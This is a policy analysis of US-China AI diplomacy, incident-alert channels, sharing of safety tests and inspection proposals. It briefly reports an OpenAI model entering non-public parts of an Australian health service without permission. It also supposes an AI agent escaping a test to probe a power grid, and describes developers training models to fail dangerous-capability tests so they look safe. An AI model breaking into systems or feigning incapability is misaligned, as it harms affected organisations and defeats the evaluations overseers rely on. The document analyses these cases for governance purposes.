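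Pressure also fails if the target doubts that compliance will bring relief. The Commission had estimated that excluding Chinese devices could create more than 3,000 European jobs even if China never changed its rules, which gives the EU a reason to keep the exclusion. On 9 September 2026, it proposed a wider procurement law. *European Commission proposes an EU preference in public contracts* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the law would shut out Chinese firms. It would let public buyers reject bidders from any country without a procurement agreement with the EU, but it still needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states (Tao and Ma, *EU's procurement act reportedly targets China*, 2026). If it passes, European hospitals could still reject Chinese companies even after China fully opened its medical market, unless China also signed such an agreement.

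## The US-China dialogue on AI, 2024 to 2026

Western governments have used access to their markets to demand specific changes from China, but the United States and China have asked much less of each other on AI. Between May 2024 and November 2026, they agreed on the need for human control of nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue about AI, and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. The terms are like-for-like because both governments made the same promises, but neither gained a right to check whether the other keeps them.

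### Geneva and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the drift to this mismatch between the delegations. But China may have sent diplomats because it wanted to talk about trade, in which case a better match of experts would not have changed its aim.

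In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping each declared that humans must keep control of any decision to launch nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on AI safety in China, says this statement resulted from the Geneva meeting. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its own restraint depend on the other's. The negotiators bargained only over when and where to announce it. The statement was therefore a case of parallel action that the two leaders chose to announce together. The two governments probably found it easy to agree because neither wanted to hand a launch decision to a machine. The statement is close to impossible to verify, since an inspector could hardly confirm that a nuclear command system leaves the decision to humans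 without learning how the system works.

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants to extend the statement to Britain, France and Russia and to add working rules for assessing risks. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. A more detailed agreement would therefore have to separate permitted uses from forbidden ones, which would be harder to check than a total ban.

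### The Beijing summit of May 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. It gave access to selected organisations so they could strengthen their defences. By July, 150 organisations in 15 countries had access, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a request for access from a Chinese think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander call the April announcement the turning point in the effort to restart official talks, but they think access to American models should stay off the agenda. They quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who calls the idea "politically radioactive" in the United States.

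Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but did not describe its scope. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) put the whole relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the AI talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. He also said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they began four months later.

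Both governments have their own reasons to want to stop powerful models from spreading, but a rule against it would burden them unequally even if its wording were the same for both. Almost all Chinese models are open, meaning that anyone can download the weights, and Chinese companies rely on this to spread their technology at home and abroad. American developers mostly keep the weights of their most capable models private. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure to restrict open models as a backdoor attempt to hold back its industry. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with missile inspections, where equal quotas covered very different shares of each side's sites.

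### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), published the next day, reports that Bessent told CNBC the two sides had agreed on an incident line. China's commerce ministry then described the New York talks as the first dialogue on AI, held as part of the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

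Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments confirmed the plan as he left. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both statements. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" a dialogue on SI, short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council wrote that they had agreed on "the establishment" of a dialogue on AI. Both statements promised a channel for incidents. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports the White House as saying that the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese statement still used "AI".

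The two presidents agreed to the channel less than a week after it was proposed. It probably helped that chips were left out and that the published terms require almost nothing. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments also planned a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They have not explained which channel would carry a warning about a military AI system.

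### Did the November exchange take place?

The American statement promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese one "in November". On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still had not announced a date as of 17 November.

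Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. This meeting may have been the whole exchange. IANS had suggested in September that the White House meant the leaders' meeting, and Bessent said shortly beforehand that Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. If so, the exchange did take place, but the two leaders also discussed trade, Taiwan and Iran in that hour. Neither government has publicly reported a separate session of experts, though officials could have met without announcing it.

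Bessent reported the main result on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the promise. The first is that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and the second is that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A missile defence system that fires automatically at incoming rockets would break the first rule but probably not the second. Neither version defines involvement, so a commander who approved a list of targets in a few seconds might satisfy both.

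China's account is even vaguer. According to the state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. The report doesn't mention military decisions. Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, but anyone who later accused China of breaking the promise could cite only an American television interview.

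| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue on AI, scope not given |
| New York, September 2026 | A line for reporting incidents | A first AI dialogue within the trade consultations |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue established; incident channel agreed | Agreement to establish both |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | AI to remain under human control |

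The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters, in the story AsiaOne carried, expected them to deal with tariff cuts and the trade truce there. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The governments have announced no AI agenda for Miami, but in Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could cover AI.

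The dialogue's link to trade is a weakness. China held its first AI session inside the trade consultations, and Treasury Secretary Bessent leads for the United States. If the trade truce collapses, the AI talks could stop too, for reasons unrelated to AI. Russia's refusal of inspections under New START showed that a dispute outside an agreement can disrupt it.

### What would trigger an alert?

Of these agreements, only the incident channel calls for a specific action by either government, which is to tell the other when something has gone wrong. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

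A case from June 2026 shows how much depends on the definition of a reportable incident. A model that the American developer OpenAI was training and testing entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records. The United States would have had to alert China if the channel covered any model that breaks into outside systems without permission, but not if it covered only serious harm. A rule limited to incidents that affect the other country would not have required an alert either, because neither China nor its computers were involved. Without an alert, China would have missed a useful warning about how such models can behave.

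Governments also have to find out about an incident before they can report it. A company's engineers would usually know first, so the channel can work only if they tell their own government quickly. China may have an advantage here because its regulators already require developers to register and test many of their models.

The published terms do not identify who would staff the channel. The treasury and commerce ministries negotiated it, but their officials are not the obvious people to interpret an urgent technical warning. Before the talks there were rumours that China might send a member of the Communist Party's top leadership to the first session. Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, thought such a senior official would help only if both sides also brought people with expertise in cyber security, intelligence and AI laboratories.

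### What could the recipient do with it?

Suppose an AI agent, a model that acts on its own, escapes from a test at a Chinese company and starts probing the network of an American electricity supplier. Within an hour, China sends an alert that lists the internet addresses the agent is using and says the company is shutting it down. American officials could then block those addresses and warn other suppliers, and they would have a reason not to treat the intrusion as an attack. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua University, argues for having a channel partly because a malfunctioning system can look like deliberate aggression.

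But a Chinese intelligence unit caught breaking in could send the same message. The recipient would need something it could check, such as whether the probing stopped when China said it would. A fuller alert is easier to believe but reveals more about the company's model and its weaknesses, which is a small version of the transparency-security trade-off. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one of them could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

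In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would fill some of these gaps. Through it, the two countries would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. Technical officials, companies and cyber security specialists would take part. Godek and Elmgren model the body on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a forum in which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when they are regular and narrow and both sides see some value in them. The review after an incident may be the most useful part, because the side that received an alert could ask why it came late or left something out.

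### Why silence proves little

A government is most likely to send an alert when the other side would discover the incident anyway. It has much less reason to report one it has contained at home, especially if the details are embarrassing. When no alerts arrive, the other government therefore has to judge whether there were no incidents or whether some went unreported.

Suppose a serious incident has a 20% chance of occurring in the rival's country in any quarter. The table shows how much a quarter without alerts should lower that estimate, depending on how often the rival reports its incidents.

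| Share of incidents the rival reports | Chance of an incident, given a silent quarter |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |
| None | 20% |

Silence is reassuring only if the recipient already believes that the rival reports nearly every incident, which it cannot easily learn from the channel itself. Suppose the recipient thinks the rival is equally likely to report 90% of incidents or only 10%, and two years pass without an alert. The probability that the rival is hiding most incidents rises from 50% to about 81% if the chance of an incident is 20% a quarter, but only to 53% if the chance is 2%. Nobody knows the true rate of serious AI incidents, so the recipient cannot tell whether the silence suggests bad faith or means almost nothing.

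This makes the duty hard to enforce by reciprocity. In the repeated game, each player has to see whether the other cooperated. A government that suspects its rival of hiding incidents might stop reporting its own. If the suspicion is wrong, the channel fails because of a mistake, and the failure would not be obvious. Missile launch notices have survived the end of New START partly because launches are visible from space, so each side can check the other's notices. An AI incident inside a company's computers is usually not visible to the other government.

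Routine messages would help a little. The two governments could exchange a statement every three months that listed reportable incidents or declared that there had been none. An official who wanted to hide an incident would then have to sign a false statement, which is riskier than failing to send an alert. Regular test messages would confirm that someone was receiving them. To verify a declaration, each side would still need evidence from inside the other's companies.

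### What the two sides mean by reciprocity

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent called for a relationship built on "balance and reciprocity". Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he presented this as the shared view of the two presidents and pointed to new boards for trade and investment. Sedensky's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (2026) reports that his remark about restoring "a spirit of reciprocity" came in a passage on trade. On AI, Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, but he did not say that the United States would hold back if China gave less. His call for reciprocity therefore concerned the general relationship more than a condition for cooperation on AI safety.

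Chinese officials use a similar formula, "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", but it covers more than exchange. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September summit that respect includes accepting the other side's political system and its "core interests and major concerns". A foreign ministry spokesperson tied the AI dialogue to the same formula on 28 September. Xinhua's Japanese service translated "reciprocity" with a word that usually means equal footing.

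Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, is also mainly concerned with equal footing. On 14 May, Cai set out three principles for cooperation. The first is reciprocity. Cai wants the two countries to exchange incident reports, methods for evaluating models, and techniques for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), detecting deepfakes and tracing where content came from. But China would not accept being drawn into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". The second principle limits the talks to high-risk subjects, so that safety does not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open models or the movement of scientists. The third is that a few powerful countries should not make the rules for everyone else.

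Cai's views are her own, but Chinese officials have taken similar positions. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Wang calls on the two countries to discuss globally applicable rules with each other. The Chinese financial outlet Yicai reported that Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" groups on 16 November, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI.

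Cai's first principle combines two demands that the United States could answer separately. It could swap test methods with China one for one and still insist on its own definition of a dangerous model. The demand for a say in the rules is probably harder to meet, since an American administration would struggle to explain to Congress why China should help define safety standards for American companies. But China may be willing to compromise on that demand. In 2022, when its companies' New York listings were at stake, it accepted American inspections of its auditors under a deal it could present as equal. The AI dialogue could offer the same kind of formal equality, though without a comparable reward for compromising.

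### The case for parallel action

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now and that the talks do not need them. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government would reduce risks because it considers this essential to its own security, whatever the other does. Talks would help both countries improve their safety methods and let each see what the other is doing. Sheehan also warns against turning the dialogue into a bargain over chips.

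Under this approach, each side can learn from the other. American researchers have worked longer on the safety of frontier models, while Chinese officials have four years' experience of writing and enforcing detailed AI rules. Sheehan doesn't ask either side to trust the other. Americans should not simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously", but a long conversation will often reveal whether those officials have thought about the problem and started work on it. Without such conversations, leaders in both countries are likely to assume that the other side is ignoring safety altogether, which gives them a reason to ignore it too.

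MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and would rule out any arrangement in which one side adopts a safety measure only because the other does. They offer the 2024 nuclear statement as a model. The statement is a weak test of the idea, though, because keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons did not require either government to give up anything it wanted, whereas delaying a profitable AI model for extra tests would.

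Parallel action can fail when a safety measure costs a country more than the harm it prevents there. Suppose a measure prevents 3 units of harm in the country that adopts it and another 3 in its rival. If the measure costs 2 units, each country gains by adopting it alone. If it costs 4, a country that acts alone loses 1, but if both act, each gains 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. Each country would therefore adopt the cheaper measure out of self-interest, but for the more expensive one it would want the other to commit too, and would need a way to verify that commitment.

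The disagreement is therefore partly about which measures matter. Sheehan's approach could achieve a good deal if the most valuable steps demand little or mainly protect the country that takes them, such as better tests before release, but it won't be enough if safety requires slowing down. Sheehan accepts that parallel action may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops, and treats binding agreements as a bonus.

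### Are the talks too weak or too risky?

Some critics want the two governments to pursue more ambitious agreements. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favours safety agreements that would probably restrain China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Triolo would like the two countries to define red lines for cyber operations, biological threats, military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that both plans require more trust than currently exists. Jeffrey Prescott, writing for the same Carnegie publication as Sheehan, warned that Trump's summit with Xi might come to look like a "fatal blunder", at which the two governments and the AI industry preferred ceremony to action.

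The record so far partly supports Prescott's complaint. More than two years after Geneva, the United States and China have a channel with no published threshold and a promise about military AI that appears in only one side's account. But the limited agenda is not clearly the reason. A plan to restrain frontier models would have had to overcome both Trump's reluctance to add guardrails and China's suspicion that safety is a pretext for holding it back, and even the modest version took four months to start.

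The opposite worry is that the talks could help a rival. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Exchanging test methods could work against that aim. A test of whether a model can design a new pathogen has to define success, and a developer could use that definition as a target. Sheehan acknowledges the problem and suggests weighing the benefits against the risks. By that measure, a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary.

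That is a sensible rule, but the two governments would have to apply it without reliable figures for either quantity, and each would tend to judge its own techniques more dangerous to share than the other's. If direct exchange seems too risky, Sheehan suggests that officials discuss their general approach to testing instead. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, also suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, and warns that distrust could hinder even that.

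## Sharing AI tests and safety research

A government that has found a better way to test AI models can trade it for a rival's methods or publish it. Holding out for an equal return makes sense only if the rival would agree to give one and the delay does little harm. Testing procedures and software rarely meet both conditions, because the giver loses little by sharing them and benefits when a rival tests its models properly. A bank of questions about making weapons is dangerous to hand over whatever the rival offers. Much safety research falls between these extremes, since it can make models more capable as well as safer.

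### How safety research can help a rival

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways joint safety work could hurt a participating state.

- It may advance the most capable models anywhere. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, improved both its safety and its performance.
- It may help the rival catch up, even if the leading state learns nothing new.
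- It may expose other secrets. To study how AI could attack a country's computer networks, researchers might need to know how those networks work.
- It may create openings for sabotage, such as a hidden flaw in software that both sides use.

They then judge four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows sabotage or misuse |
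|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols, which are written procedures for testing or managing AI, carry the least risk because they mostly record what everyone involved already knows. The main danger is political, since a state may shape a standard to favour its own companies.

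Verification researchers look for ways to check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Countries can agree beforehand what a method may reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. But designing a check that runs on AI chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips, and a rival could plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. To reduce that risk, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

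Shared infrastructure does worse because it has many uses. A computing cluster built for safety research can also train a harmful model. Evaluations carry a less obvious risk. To find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, testers have to draw out its best performance (called elicitation), and the same techniques can improve a product. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly raised their scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their systems.

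These ratings are the researchers' judgements and cover only risks. An area with moderate risks may still be worth pursuing if the benefits are large, and Bucknall and colleagues say that governments need not avoid evaluations or infrastructure. The areas are also broad. Evaluations, for example, include tests for biased answers, which reveal almost nothing of military value, and tests of hacking ability, which may reveal a lot.

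### A testing protocol and a bank of dangerous questions

Suppose the United States has two documents about testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons. The first is a protocol that requires testers to ask every question several times, record the model's settings and report the margin of error. The second contains 200 questions about growing and spreading a pathogen, with the correct answers.

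If Chinese testers adopt the protocol, Americans can interpret their results. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's AI safety institute, shows why the margin of error matters. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 may be no better. A Chinese report that gave only the scores could mislead American readers. The United States therefore gains from giving China the protocol, even if China doesn't share one in return.

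Sharing a test's questions and answers is riskier. The answers alone could help someone make a weapon. A developer could also train its model to answer the questions or, to make the model look safe, train it to fail them. A model that could answer 60% of all such questions might then score 5% on the 200 it had seen and still 60% on any others. Testers would have misleading evidence that a dangerous model was harmless.

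A reciprocity condition would not solve this. If China handed over 200 questions in return, each side would have another set of dangerous answers, and neither could still rely on its own questions to test the other's models. The United States should withhold the questions for security reasons, and those reasons would still apply if China shared just as many.

A party that keeps its test questions private can still share information about them. ISED recommends that testers explain how they built and checked a sensitive dataset, perhaps with artificial examples, and show the contents only to vetted recipients with a legitimate need. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposes similar levels of disclosure in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Bucknall and colleagues also point to early trials of secure computing environments that keep the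 questions private during a test. Two rivals could use such an environment only if both trusted the equipment.

### Joint testing among partners

Britain and the United States, which set up the first government AI safety institutes, signed an agreement on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), they intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, test at least one publicly available model together and explore staff exchanges. They would also share information across all their work, as far as laws and contracts allowed. The summary mentions no requirement that either side match the other's contribution. In December 2024 the two institutes published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1, carried out before the model's release.

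A wider network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, formed in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

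The members have published three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, they tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 on two software platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, they also recorded details such as limits on answer length so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results.

The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The same three countries led the third exercise, on AI agents, which was published in July 2025. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among its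 subjects. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

The exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods, and they led to written guidance that the members completed around the time of their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that this first document covers how to choose tests and compare results, as well as elicitation. NAAIMES (2026) wrote it for independent testers and expects governments and businesses outside the network to benefit too. China can therefore use the guidance without joining or giving anything in return.

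### What the members owe one another

At their first meeting, the members promised to share research, results from domestic tests and technical tools "as appropriate", which leaves each member to decide how much to share. UK AISI's list of participants in the third exercise does not include the United States, and the Australian account of the second does not name it either, but the United States has remained a member. This arrangement is close to what Keohane called diffuse reciprocity.

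A stricter rule would probably have kept the network small. Kenya has no frontier developer, so it could not offer Britain or the United States test results on comparable models in return. It can contribute knowledge of languages that other members' testers do not speak, which is useful because a model's safeguards may work in English but fail in another language.

Trust among the members still has limits. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts the British and American institutes' information into three groups.

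- They should share testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident and lessons about running an institute by default.
- They should decide case by case about detailed test methods, early research, risk forecasts and the results of tests on released models.
- They should not give the whole network access to unreleased models, results from those models before release, or detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers.

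Thurnherr is cautious about sharing sensitive material mainly because leaks could help competitors or criminals, and because companies might stop cooperating with an institute that passed on their secrets. An equal contribution from another member would not remove either problem. Thurnherr does accept sharing such material with individual trusted allies, and the joint test of o1 fits that pattern.

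Incident definitions are also a good candidate for sharing with China. Bucknall and colleagues include them among the protocols that rivals could develop together, and the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 still has no published definition of an incident.

### China's place outside the network

China was not among the founding members, and some Chinese commentators objected even before the network was launched. In a state newspaper, Li and Li's *Can't leave China out of AI* (2024) argued that Beijing should help set global norms. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the AI summit in Paris. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes this as an attempt to gain a place in international discussions.

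CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA's main purpose was to represent China abroad. The coalition had government support but apparently no staff or budget of its own, and it did not test models. A like-for-like exchange of test results would therefore have to involve its member institutions, several of which run evaluations. That would be hard for the United States, which in March 2025 added BAAI to its Entity List of foreign organisations subject to trade restrictions.

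Other members of the network have had some contact with Chinese institutions. Singer and colleagues report that the British institute had reached out to Chinese organisations and that Singapore had worked with BAAI on red-teaming. In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed meeting in Shanghai on evaluations and standards. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that more than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea. It names no institute from the network, so the meeting is weak evidence of any official link.

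Academic contact is much older. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field had no foreign author.

### Testing Chinese models without permission

The United States can test many of China's best models without an agreement with China because their weights are public. The American institute, known since June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has repeatedly tested such models. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 tests and found the DeepSeek models far easier to hijack, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. It later estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI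 race* reported.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. The Chinese model, released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as an American model from the previous December, and its hacking ability was similar to that of one from February.

CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together the next month. They published the results on 23 July, a week after the model came out and before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not mention whether Moonshot consented to the tests. In a simulated attack on a small company's network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

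The comparison depended on unequal access. The testers ran the closed American models with their safeguards switched off, which ordinary users cannot do. Chinese researchers with K3's weights can therefore repeat the tests on K3 but not those on the American models. They may also doubt the testers' motives, since Digital Watch links CAISI's work to a government plan to secure American leadership in AI. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that, after K3 appeared, Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models, so a Chinese developer might well see an American test as the first step towards a ban.

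This imbalance makes "equal access" hard to define. If each government could test whatever models the other country's companies publish, the United States could examine many of China's strongest models, but China could not examine most leading American ones. If each had to open its best models to the other's testers with safeguards off, China would give up little for the models it already publishes, while American companies would have to expose what they guard most closely. Even two American companies found such an exchange difficult. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI only "nearly agreed" to stress-test each other's public models.

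China also has little to bargain with here, because it cannot trade access that its companies give away. It could gain leverage if they stopped publishing their weights. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, warn that the Chinese government's support for open models may not last. Even now, an inspector would want some things that published weights don't provide, such as the training data and access to models still in development.

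The United States could reciprocate without giving up much by telling Chinese developers about the flaws its testers find in their models. ISED notes that developers may need such details to make their models safer. For an open model, this would mostly benefit later versions, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

### Should governments share safety research unconditionally?

The best argument for unconditional sharing is that a rival's accident can hurt everyone. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. An accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war, so the United States gained even if it learned nothing in return. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. An AI technique that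 reliably stopped models from copying themselves without permission might be a modern equivalent.

There is some evidence that Chinese institutions use what others publish. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by Singer, Elmgren and Guest, reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory used Britain's Inspect software to assess serious risks from Chinese and foreign models. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments closely modelled on those that developers had made at a summit in Seoul. No treaty required either step. Publication also avoids the new American limits on funding research with Chinese institutions, because those institutions can use a published method without a joint project.

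Using a method does not mean acting on its results. The free-riding objection is that a rival may accept other people's safety work while doing little itself, and the Seoul commitments illustrate it. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the commitments had fulfilled them by mid-2025, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. A rival that gets its safety research free could also spend the savings on more powerful models.

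Free-riding is less of a problem, however, when countries share knowledge than when they restrain their own development. A country that delays a profitable model on its own may lose customers to its rival, but one that publishes a testing method can keep using it, and both countries are safer if the rival uses it too. Withholding the method to punish the rival would make the rival's models more dangerous. China has also contributed to safety research without any formal exchange. Singer and colleagues mention Chinese surveys of alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems follow human intentions, and a Chinese set of tests for catastrophic risks.

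The harder objection is that some safety research may do more for capability than for safety. Suppose a technique cuts a model's risk of causing a serious accident by a third, but companies then use such models twice as much because they are more reliable. The expected number of accidents rises by a third, because 2/3 × 2 = 4/3. The technique reduces accidents only if use grows by less than half. Exchanging it for a similar Chinese technique could lead to even more accidents, since both countries might then expand their use of AI.

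An equal return helps when the main risk of sharing is that a rival catches up. If American methods for measuring programming ability would also improve Chinese models, comparable Chinese methods could make up for the lost lead. Elicitation techniques for ordinary skills are the clearest case for a reciprocity condition, although it is hard in practice to decide which techniques it should cover. The network's public guidance already covers elicitation, and general advice probably reveals little of value, but a tested set of prompts that makes a model much better at programming would be worth trading.

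## Proposals for reciprocal inspection of AI laboratories and data centres

Two rivals can exchange test methods without inspecting each other's sites, but if they agree to limit the AI they build, each will also want to know what the other's computers are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Several groups of researchers have proposed mutual inspections to settle such doubts. Governments could start visiting known data centres now, but visits require many staff and expose secrets. Tools that would reveal less are still prototypes, and no method reliably finds a small hidden site.

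### Three ways to check a claim

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group that includes American and Chinese researchers. It draws on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify together and where the limits lie. It then examines how to turn a broad goal into a concrete claim that someone could check, and discusses three complementary approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, which broadly rely on people, calculation and equipment respectively. The last two examples below use claims from *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), an article by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification tools.

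- **Oversight.** A company claims that it tested a model for knowledge of biological weapons before releasing it. Inspectors read the test records and question the staff, much as American inspectors do with Chinese auditors.
- **Proof.** A company claims that a training run is using the agreed code and data. While the run is under way, it hands over digital fingerprints of the work, short codes that would change if anyone altered the records. Inspectors later repeat randomly chosen pieces of the work and compare the results.
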